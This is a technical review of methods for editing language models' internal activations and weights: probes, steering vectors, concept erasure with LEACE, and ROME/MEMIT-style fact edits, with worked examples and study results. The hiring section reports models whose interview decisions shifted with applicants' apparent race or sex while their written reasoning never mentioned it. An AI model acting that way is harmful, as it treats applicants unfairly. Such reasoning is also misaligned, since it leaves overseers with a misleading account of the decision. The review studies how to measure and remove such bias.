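REMEDI's edit vector for an attribute can also test whether an entity's activation already contains that attribute. The score is the dot product h_entity · d, where h_entity is the activation and d is the edit vector. Suppose the activation for London Bridge is (2, 1), the vector for "is located in London" is (1, 0.5), and the vector for "is located in Arizona" is (−1, 1.5). London scores 2.5 and Arizona −0.5, so the probe predicts that the model will place the bridge in London. Adding the Arizona vector changes the activation to (1, 2.5). London now scores 2.25 and Arizona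 2.75, so the probe predicts Arizona.

To predict errors, Hernandez and colleagues compared the score of the true attribute with that of a false one. They measured success with φ, the correlation between predicted and actual errors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In GPT-J, φ was 0.26 for facts learned in training and 0.24 for facts stated in the prompt. A classifier trained directly on examples of the model's errors reached 0.93 on both. In Llama-2-13B, REMEDI's vectors reached 0.19 and 0.07, respectively.

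Vectors that almost always changed the preferred answer were therefore poor at detecting errors, whereas the math probes detected errors well but steered badly. Good detection doesn't seem necessary for a successful edit, either. Detecting errors this way also requires knowing the true attribute in advance and having a false one for comparison.

### Moving a birth year

An operator can specify a numeric value differently, by moving an activation some distance along a scale. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, looked for such scales in Llama 2 and several other models. For each of six properties, including birth year, population and latitude, they took 1,000 well-known people or places, recorded the model's activation for each one and prompted the model for the value. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression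 that finds a few directions along which the activations vary together with the answers.

For birth years in Llama-2-13B, seven directions accounted for 91% of the variance in the answers. The remaining 9% corresponds to a typical error of √0.09, or 30%, of the spread in birth years, which would be 30 years if the spread were 100. The regression was fitted to the model's answers rather than reference values, so if the model gives 1816 for Lovelace, 1816 is the target value even if it is wrong. These directions therefore describe what the model is about to answer, which is useful for changing the answer but not for checking whether it is true.

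To change an answer, the researchers added a multiple of one direction to the activations around the end of the person's name, in five neighboring layers. The philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902, and the unedited model answers correctly. Strengths from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.1 along the fifth direction, gave these years:

| Strength | Stated birth year |
|---|---|
| −1.0 to −0.7 | 1880 |
| −0.6 to −0.1 | 1882 |
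| 0 to 0.1 | 1902 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1957 |
| 0.5 | 1964 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1968 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 2012 |

The stated year rises with the strength, but in jumps of up to 44 years. None of these settings gives 1901 or 1903, so edits along this direction may not be able to make a one-year correction, such as changing Lovelace's from 1816 to 1815. Populations jumped much further. The unedited model gave the town of Zittau 40,000 inhabitants, but pushing toward larger values produced answers of 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model is more likely to output numbers common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

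The main measure was the rank correlation between the strength of the push on the activations and the value the model stated, which averaged 0.84 for birth years. This shows how consistently a stronger push gives a later year, but it doesn't show whether the model ever states the year the operator wants. If the operator wanted 1903 and increasingly strong pushes gave 1880, 1902 and 1929, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though the model never stated 1903.

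The first direction was the most closely related to the answers, but it wasn't the best one for changing them. As pushes along it toward earlier years grew stronger, the model's answer for Popper's birth year moved to 1619, then forward to 1888 and back to 1815. Its rank correlation for Popper was 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the fifth direction.

Pushing activations along a birth-year direction also shifted the year of death, with an average rank correlation of 0.68. Across all the properties tested in Llama-2-13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. The gap was smaller in Llama-2-7B, at 0.65 against 0.53. The directions may partly encode numerical size in general rather than one particular property.

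Some of this movement is reasonable, because if someone was born a century later than the model's first answer, the year of death must change too. But correcting Lovelace's birth year by one year should not change her death year, 1852. Heinzerling and Inui were not trying to correct errors, and many of their edits, including the one for Popper, replaced a right answer with a wrong one. To correct a real error this way, an operator would have to know the right year and adjust the edit's strength until the model output it.

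### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, to test a method that is supposed to identify the part of an activation that encodes a city's country, the tester runs the model on a prompt about Tokyo, copies that part of the activation, and inserts it in place of the corresponding part for Paris. The model should then answer Japan when asked for Paris's country, but still answer Europe when asked for its continent.

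This operation is called an interchange intervention. Its advantage over adding a long vector is that the inserted part takes a value that a real input produces, which reduces the risk of creating activations unlike any the later layers have processed. (The combination of Tokyo's country with the rest of Paris may still be unusual.)

*MIB* (2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the part of RAVEL that covers the country, continent and language of cities. Half of its test prompts are about the attribute that the intervention should change, and half are about another attribute. A method therefore has to separate the attributes to get much more than half the prompts right. A method that changes nothing gets about half right, and so does one that replaces all the information about Paris with information about Tokyo when only the country should change.

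A test that asked only about the intended attribute would make REMEDI's efficacy figure and the rank correlations for birth years look better than they should. But even a perfect score on RAVEL would not show that a method can correct real errors. RAVEL takes its new values from other entities chosen by the tester, and its edits make the model wrong about the named city. If an edit moves a European city to Japan, the benchmark also rewards the model for still placing that city in Europe, even though Japan is in Asia.

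### Choosing layers by attribution

In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) introduce MEGA, a method that chooses where to intervene by analyzing successful edits instead of training a probe. They first edited facts with four existing methods. They then used attribution to split each answer's log-probability into contributions from the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, and compared these contributions before and after the edits. The new answer gained most of its support from attention in the middle and late layers, while attention and feed-forward parts together reduced support for the old answer.

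MEGA intervenes in those layers. It collects activations from prompts for the old and the new fact, compresses them to 512 dimensions, and learns a map h → Ah + b that makes the old fact's activations resemble the new fact's. MEGA applies the map only when a separate detector detects that a prompt concerns the edited fact. The weights don't change, but the edit lasts across prompts for as long as the operator keeps the map and the detector running alongside the model.

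Cao and colleagues tested 120 edits from CounterFact and 120 from Popular, a dataset about well-known entities that also tests the consequences of an edit. They compared MEGA with ROME and with SAKE, a similar method published by Scialanga and colleagues in 2025 that intervenes only at the last layer. The results for LLaMA2-7B, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Test | MEGA | SAKE | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
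| CounterFact | Edited prompt | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| CounterFact | Reworded prompts | 91 | 83 | 81 |
| CounterFact | Unrelated facts preserved | 89 | 84 | 91 |
| Popular | Edited prompt | 82 | 47 | 99 |
| Popular | Consequences, first type | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Popular | Consequences, second type | 25 | 24 | 4 |
| Popular | Other facts about the subject preserved | 33 | 48 | 53 |

On CounterFact, MEGA did somewhat better than SAKE on every test in the table, and much better than ROME when a prompt cast doubt on the new fact. On Popular, MEGA usually produced the new answer but rarely the facts that follow from it, and it preserved only a third of the other facts about the same subject. The paper's abstract describes MEGA's performance as strong on both datasets, but MEGA averaged 42% on Popular for this model, below ROME's 50%.

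The comparison with SAKE somewhat supports choosing layers by attribution. But Cao and colleagues didn't compare these layers with ones chosen by a probe, so the results don't show that attribution chooses layers better than probing does. Attribution also left many layers to choose from. In GPT2-XL, the best range was layers 15–40 for CounterFact and 31–47 for Popular.

MEGA doesn't find the right answer. The operator supplies the new fact, and neither dataset is a collection of errors that these models made.

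### Editing what the model has read

The most precise edits to date come from tasks where the prompt contains everything the model needs. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used a method called DISCOVER to describe activations as combinations of symbols, called fillers, and their positions, called roles. In "cats chase dogs", for example, "cats" fills the subject role and "dogs" fills the object role.

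In a simplified version, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and a two-letter list is a vector with one component per position. The list CA is (3, 1). To change the first letter to B, one subtracts the vector for "C in first position", (3, 0), and adds the vector for "B in first position", (2, 0). The result is (2, 1), the vector for BA.

In a real network, the information is spread over all the components. DISCOVER therefore learns a vector f for each filler and a vector r for each role, multiplies every component of one by every component of the other (the tensor product, f ⊗ r), adds up these products for all the pairs in the input, and applies a linear transformation:

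h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The researchers fitted these vectors so that the formula reproduced the model's activations as closely as possible. As in the toy example, an edit subtracts the old pair's contribution and adds the new pair's.

The tests used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and covered arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. For example, the model should answer −14 when given −2 + 3 × −4, but −34 after an edit that replaces the 3 with an 8. Other edits moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject or changed which function a piece of code called. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 trials each, the model gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases on average. The unedited model solved only 76% of the logic problems, so some failures may be due to the difficulty of the task rather than a faulty edit.

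DISCOVER may work better than a probe's direction partly because it predicts the activation from the content, whereas a probe predicts the content from the activation. Its vectors are therefore closer to patterns than to filters. DISCOVER also edits every token that should contain the changed information, at every layer. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the token itself, replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but moving one to a new role worked much less often.

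This precision depends on knowing the structure of the task. The researchers had to specify the possible roles themselves, and they fitted the vectors for most tasks on 200,000 examples. The edits also changed the model's representation of its prompt, not a fact stored in its weights, and lasted only for that prompt. Typing 8 instead of 3 would have had the same result. To correct Lovelace's birth year with DISCOVER, one would first have to show that the model's knowledge of people has a similar structure, with "year of birth" as a role and 1815 as a filler.

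### Where the right value could come from

An operator who knows the right value can also put it in the prompt, and weight edits require a supplied value too. Writing into activations therefore has to work better than these alternatives. REMEDI did better than a prompt on GPT-J, but the prompts had to get the model to replace true facts with invented ones, which may be harder than correcting an error. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that most of their examples work in GPT-4, now an old model, without REMEDI.

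A probe could supply the value to write. If a model answers 1816 but an attribute probe reads 1815 from its activations, a program could put 1815 into a sentence and use REMEDI to write it back. None of these studies tried this. The probe would need to be much more precise than the birth-year regression is likely to be, though one that ranks a short list of candidate answers might be accurate enough. The procedure could correct an error only when the model encodes the right answer but does not express it, because it would write a wrong stored answer back into the model.

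## Finding and removing bias with probes

Correcting a wrong birth year requires knowing the right year, but removing a bias may require no new information. Suppose a model recommends a job applicant for an interview, then rejects the same résumé when the name at the top suggests a different race. The fault lies in the model's use of race. If the model had no information about the applicant's race, it would have to treat both versions alike, and nobody would need to know which recommendation was right. A probe supplies little information about the right answer, but this matters much less when the goal is to remove a bias.

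Deleting information doesn't fix every bias. If a speech recognizer makes more mistakes with Indian accents than with English ones, deleting its information about accents doesn't help it identify the words the speaker said.

### Finding attributes and concepts

Probes can read personal attributes from models whose task doesn't require that information. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, trained linear probes on every layer of the speech recognizers Whisper-medium, HuBERT-large and Wav2Vec2-large. The probes predicted each speaker's sex, age group and accent from the average activation over a recording. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights every class equally. At the best layer, the probes reached 0.92–0.94 for sex (chance is 0.50), 0.54–0.70 for accent (chance is 0.19) and 0.35–0.40 for age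 group (chance is 0.20).

In February 2026, a team from MIT and UC San Diego published a much broader search, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, in *Science*. It covered 512 concepts in five classes, which MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists as fears, experts, moods, location preferences, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. To find the concept "conspiracy theorist", for example, the researchers compared a model's activations on 100 prompts about conspiracies with its activations on 100 other prompts.

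Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues explain the method in an early version of the paper, *Aggregate and conquer* (2025). At each layer, they train a nonlinear classifier f, called a recursive feature machine, to predict from an activation h whether the concept is present. They then compute the gradient ∇f, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, at each of the n training activations, and average the products of these gradients with themselves:

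M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

M is largest along the directions that most affect the prediction. The researchers retrain f with more weight on those directions, recompute M, and repeat. The leading eigenvector of the final M becomes the concept's vector. For example, if f depended only on the first component of h, every gradient would lie along (1, 0), and so would the vector. The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of each layer's vector to that layer's activations at every token.

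The early version tested detection on seven benchmarks, using two Llama models and Gemma-2-9B. On one set of hallucinated answers, the method was 93.8% accurate with Llama-3.1-8B, only one point better than the best single-layer linear probe. On a broader set, it was 84.6% accurate, compared with 78.6% for the best single-layer linear probe. Linear regressions combined across layers reached 84.0% on that set, so most of the gain came from combining layers.

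Beaglehole and colleagues also steered models toward political leanings, other languages and different people named Newton. When they steered models to translate Python programs into JavaScript, directions from regressions and from recursive feature machines worked better than mean differences. Marks and Tegmark found the opposite for truth labels, so the mean difference isn't always the better choice for steering. Beaglehole and colleagues call it surprising that steering with a direction found by classification can make a model translate a program, and they leave the explanation open.

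A vector for "conspiracy theorist" shows that a model can play the role when told to, but it isn't evidence that the model is biased toward conspiracy theories. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) describes how the 512-concept dataset activates a concept by starting the prompt with an instruction, for instance to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. Finding a bias requires testing whether the model's ordinary decisions depend on the attribute.

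Davarmanesh and colleagues also found that steering success depends heavily on which token supplies the activations for building the vector. Each prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply. The *Science* study had used the third. The newer method can instead choose a token at each layer, according to how much attention it pays to the instruction. The share of concepts that each choice could steer in Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, was:

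| Class | First token | Third token | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 |
| Places | 76.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 49.3 | 78.2 |

Further changes to the training labels and the choice of layers raised the average to about 95%. A failed attempt with one token and one set of layers is therefore weak evidence that a concept can't be steered. This is another reason to be cautious about the zero corrections on trivia questions. But steering toward a fear or a mood requires only a general shift in the text, while correcting a fact requires one particular answer.

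### Erasing an attribute

Erasure removes an attribute from activations instead of pushing them toward a chosen value. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced an early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in 2020. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then uses projection (with α = 1) to remove each activation's component along the classifier's weights. It repeats both steps on the resulting activations until a new classifier does no better than chance.

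The earlier example with two components shows why one step isn't enough. Let c now be +1 for women and −1 for men, with x₁ = c + n and x₂ = n + e, where n is some unrelated property and e is a little noise. The best classifier uses the direction (1.1, −1). Removing it leaves only the combination x₁ + 1.1x₂ = c + 2.1n + 1.1e, which still contains c, and a new classifier is right 68% of the time. A second step removes that combination too, which leaves nothing of the activation.

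INLP also removes more dimensions than necessary from real activations, although they have more to spare. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used INLP to erase information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Their own method, LEACE, removed 17 dimensions and left no information about part of speech that a linear classifier could use.

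LEACE transforms an activation x as follows:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. W rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [w·(x − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ_X⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference between the group means and Σ_X is the covariance of all the activations. LEACE thus uses both kinds of direction: the filter w measures how much to remove, and the pattern δ is the direction along which to remove it.

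In the example, δ = (2, 0), w is proportional to (1.1, −1), and μ is zero if there are as many women as men. LEACE leaves x₂ unchanged and replaces x₁ with x₂/1.1, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. A woman and a man who both have n = 1.1 and e = 0 have activations (2.1, 1.1) and (0.1, 1.1), and LEACE turns both into (1, 1.1). Setting x₁ to zero would also prevent linear probes from detecting the attribute, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of about 1.09.

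Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess on any convex loss if and only if all groups have the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean. For a convex loss, the average loss is at least the loss at the average output. If the means are equal, the classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess. Their method, LEACE, makes the means equal with the smallest average squared change to the activations that any linear map plus a constant can achieve.

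They tested it on short biographies by erasing gender from BERT's final representation and then predicting each person's profession. After the erasure, classifiers could predict gender no better than by guessing, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations.

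### Limits of the guarantee

Two groups can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one component x of the activation is −1 or 1 for women and −3 or 3 for men, with equal probability. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but |x| separates the groups perfectly. A feed-forward layer can compute |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear probe can then read the attribute in the next layer. Later layers may also retrieve the attribute from other token positions if LEACE erased it at only one.

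He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found strong nonlinear traces in four image models. They erased attributes of faces with LEACE and tried to recover them on new pictures. Linear probes had an average AUROC of only 0.54–0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90. (The linear probes did slightly better than chance because LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it.)

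Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer in turn to keep later layers from recovering a concept, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers had changed. They tested this by erasing information about parts of speech from LLaMA-7B. The model's loss at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Erasing a concept that the model needs makes its predictions worse, just as removing the overthinking direction made medical answers less accurate.

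An unwanted attribute can be hard to separate from the information a task needs. In a study of chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, He and colleagues set the task of detecting a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. It would then average about 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without, so it would carry information about tubes. LEACE makes these two averages equal, so it has to distort or destroy the score.

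In the X-rays, LEACE lowered the AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs with a linear probe from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that removes only the difference between images with the same diagnosis reduced it less, to 0.865. Given the diagnosis, the best attackers could still detect the tubes after either method, with an AUROC of about 0.77, down from 0.87.

The same conflict may explain why the gender gap returned in the biographies. Some professions are mostly female, so equalizing the overall means of women and men doesn't equalize them within each profession. A retrained classifier can use the difference that remains.

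### Hiring decisions

The strongest evidence that internal edits can reduce bias comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models to decide whether to interview job applicants, using real information technology résumés and changing only the names to suggest a different race or sex. Each prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and they averaged the results over the four.

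With simple prompts, the instructions worked, and interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by less than about two percentage points in the four open models tested. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6–9 points in one such setting. The bias favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex.

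To remove the bias in the open models, Karvonen and Marks computed the mean activations for each group from a separate set of artificial prompts. They divided each component of the difference by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u for race and another for sex. At every layer and token, they then applied affine concept editing:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The constant b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values along u. If those averages are 8 and 10, every activation's value along u is set to 9. Plain projection would set it to 0, moving activations far from both groups. This may be why plain projection left the Gemma-3 models, whose activations are unusually large, unable to give valid answers in early tests.

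After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumés listed membership in a college's alumni network instead of names. Without the edit, the models favored applicants affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The directions came from prompts that identified race in other ways, so they seem to capture something more general than the names.

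The cost to other abilities varied. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy changed as follows, in percent:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92 | 79.82 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67 | 75.19 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29 | 76.18 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19 | 69.48 |

In settings without bias, the share of applicants that the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

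The edit lacks LEACE's guarantee, so a new linear probe might still recover race. Dividing by the standard deviations usually turns u away from the mean difference, so removing the component along u can leave the group means unequal. But Karvonen and Marks measured the interview decisions themselves, which is a better test of fairness than a probe's reading. Their measure is an average, though, so the gap could be near zero even if individual decisions still change with the name, as long as the changes in each direction balance.

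Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) to remove racial bias from two smaller models. It reduced the bias by only about 50% and generalized poorly to prompts with a different format. Karvonen and Marks's own study covered only two racial groups and two sexes, and its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions.

### Speech recognition

Bourrel and colleagues had much less success with speech recognizers. They measured bias as the difference in word error rate between groups, where word error rate is roughly the share of words that a recognizer gets wrong. HuBERT's error rate was 11.96% for native Spanish speakers reading an English passage and 3.30% for native English speakers. They steered the model's activations for each disadvantaged group toward those for a group with fewer errors, using either the mean difference or a probe's weights at a single layer.

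After a broad search, the researchers reran 22 settings. In nine of them, the error rate fell and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero, but every reduction was smaller than 0.7 percentage points. The largest, based on 36 recordings, came from steering the activations for Spanish speakers toward those for English speakers, which lowered the Spanish speakers' error rate to 11.27% and closed about 8% of the gap. Because the researchers picked promising settings for many of the reruns, even these small gains may be overestimates.

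A large change in a probe's reading didn't ensure a better transcript. In one Wav2Vec2 setting, steering the activations for men's recordings toward those for women's raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the word error rate also rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. A probe's reading is especially weak evidence that an edit worked when the edit was made along the probe's own direction.

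The researchers also tested whether the layers with the most accurate probes were the best ones to steer. For sex in Whisper, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the largest steering benefit was 0.004. The best probe was at layer 9 and the best steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, with the best probe at layer 13 and the best steering at layer 12. The HuBERT correlation had a p-value of 0.0014, but the test treats layers as independent, and neighboring layers have similar activations. Probe accuracy may help narrow the search for a layer to steer in some models, but an operator would still have to try other layers to find out whether it did.

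The hiring and speech studies differ in several ways that could explain their results. Karvonen and Marks moved both groups to a midpoint at every layer, while Bourrel and colleagues pushed one group toward another at one layer, which required knowing each speaker's group. The most important difference is probably the task. A hiring model can ignore an applicant's race and still decide from the rest of the résumé, but a speech recognizer that never learned to understand an accent lacks the knowledge to produce a better transcript, so its errors resemble those caused by missing facts.

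Erasing accent information at every layer of the same recognizers would help test this explanation. If the gap in errors stayed the same, the recognizers' use of accent information would probably not be the cause, and training them on more speech from the affected speakers would be a more promising remedy.

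## Editing weights and whether locating a fact helps

A weight edit is meant to change one fact in a model and leave everything else the same, whereas further training changes weights throughout the network. The operator first has to choose which of the model's many matrices to edit. The best-known methods locate the fact inside the model and edit it there, so their results help show whether knowing where a model represents a fact makes the fact easier to change.

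### A feed-forward layer as a store of facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which treats a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The layer's first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming activation into a long vector k, the key. Its second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. At the last token of "Ada Lovelace", the key identifies her and the value contains some of what the model has learned about her. ROME leaves the keys unchanged and edits W so that one key retrieves a different value.

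To find the right layers, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the researchers save all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model then usually fails to answer "Seattle". The third run repeats the noisy one but restores a single saved activation, at one layer and one token. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more that activation matters for recalling the fact.

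Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

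Causal tracing changes activations and measures the effect on the model's output, while a probe only tests what information can be decoded from them. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same activation. A probe may detect information that later layers don't use, and tracing may find a large effect where a linear probe detects nothing. Evidence about whether tracing helps with editing therefore doesn't show whether probes do.

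### How ROME writes a fact

ROME first computes the key k by averaging the keys that the subject's name produces after various short random texts. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs it. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Ada Lovelace is a", which helps preserve her other attributes. Finally, ROME changes the weights:

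W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia.

Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Before the edit, the layer maps k to itself, so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The new matrix W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still maps (0, 1) to itself. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which the old matrix also left unchanged, now maps to (0, 1.4) because it resembles the edited key.

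C can reduce the spill-over for common keys. The edit changes the output for any key x by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k)·x. If x = (0.6, 0.8) is so common that C = I + 9xxᵀ, then C⁻¹k = (0.676, −0.432), and the output for x changes only to about (0.51, 0.89). The output for the rarer key (0, 1) changes much more, to about (0.64, 0.36). The vector C⁻¹k resembles a probe's filter Σ⁻¹δ because it responds strongly to the edited key and weakly to the directions in which ordinary keys vary most.

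On CounterFact's invented facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer to the old one on 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the model preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. However, ROME's edits work in only one direction. After an edit to Lovelace's birth year, the model could still give its old answer when asked which daughter of Lord Byron was born in 1815.

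### Editing many facts

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes thousands at once and spreads each change about evenly over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives its update for one layer as

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the keys of the new facts and the columns of M are the desired values. ROME forces its one new value to be exact, while MEMIT trades the accuracy of new values against changes to old ones. In the example with C = I, a single MEMIT edit moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and the output for (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 1.1). In practice, C's scale sets how strongly the method protects old keys.

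*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds stricter protection. It takes a sample of keys to preserve, finds the directions in which those keys have practically no component, and makes the edit act only on components in those directions. Suppose the sample contains only (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring a term that limits the size of the edit, AlphaEdit maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves the output for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. The unprotected key (0, 1) now maps to (0.75, 0.25). If the sample contained both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), no direction would remain and AlphaEdit could not make the edit. Real keys have thousands of components, so far more independent directions are available, but their number is still finite.

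The guarantee covers only the edited layer's output for the sampled keys. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 and largely confirmed the published scores. The model preferred the new answer in 99.3% of cases, but its success on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, which shows that facts outside the sample do change. They describe ROME and MEMIT, unlike AlphaEdit, as having no term that protects existing knowledge, but their versions of the two formulas leave out C, which approximately provides that protection.

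### Does tracing show which layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that edits generalized best in the middle layers, close to where tracing effects peaked on average. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether this also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing locates one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, editing each fact should work best near its own layer.

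They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, then used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one, separately at each of nine layers. They expressed both results as fractions of the possible increase in probability. If the right answer's probability is 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noisy one, a restoration that raises it to 0.462 has a tracing effect of 0.5. An edit that raises the false answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 also has a success of 0.5, since the maximum is 1.

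For many facts, tracing effects peaked outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit in GPT-J, but ROME still edited these facts successfully. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. A regression on the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

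These percentages make the choice of layer look more informative than it was. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably came from that layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But the result also held for measures with more room to vary. For success on reworded prompts, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead.

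Perhaps writing a false fact is the wrong task for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other kinds of edit, using ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. For the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, the variants were:

- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the university's name.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
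- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain".
- Fact forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even when noise hides the name, which closely matches what tracing measures.

The share of variance in edit success that each regression explained, in percent, was as follows for some of the combinations:

| Edit | Method | Tracing alone | Layer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a false fact | ROME | 1.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
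| Tracing reversal | ROME | 1.7 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| Fact erasure | ROME | 1.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Fact amplification | ROME | 2.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning of five layers | 10.0 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The last row shows the largest gain from tracing in any combination, only 3.2 points. Even for fact forcing, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

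Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose several layers together add 3 to the logit of "Spain". An edit in another layer that adds 10 to the logit of "Sweden" makes the model answer "Sweden", although the layers that raise the logit of "Spain" haven't changed. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and tracing shows only which ones happen to store it. One difficulty, which the researchers note, is that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the point at which information enters the residual stream must matter to some extent.

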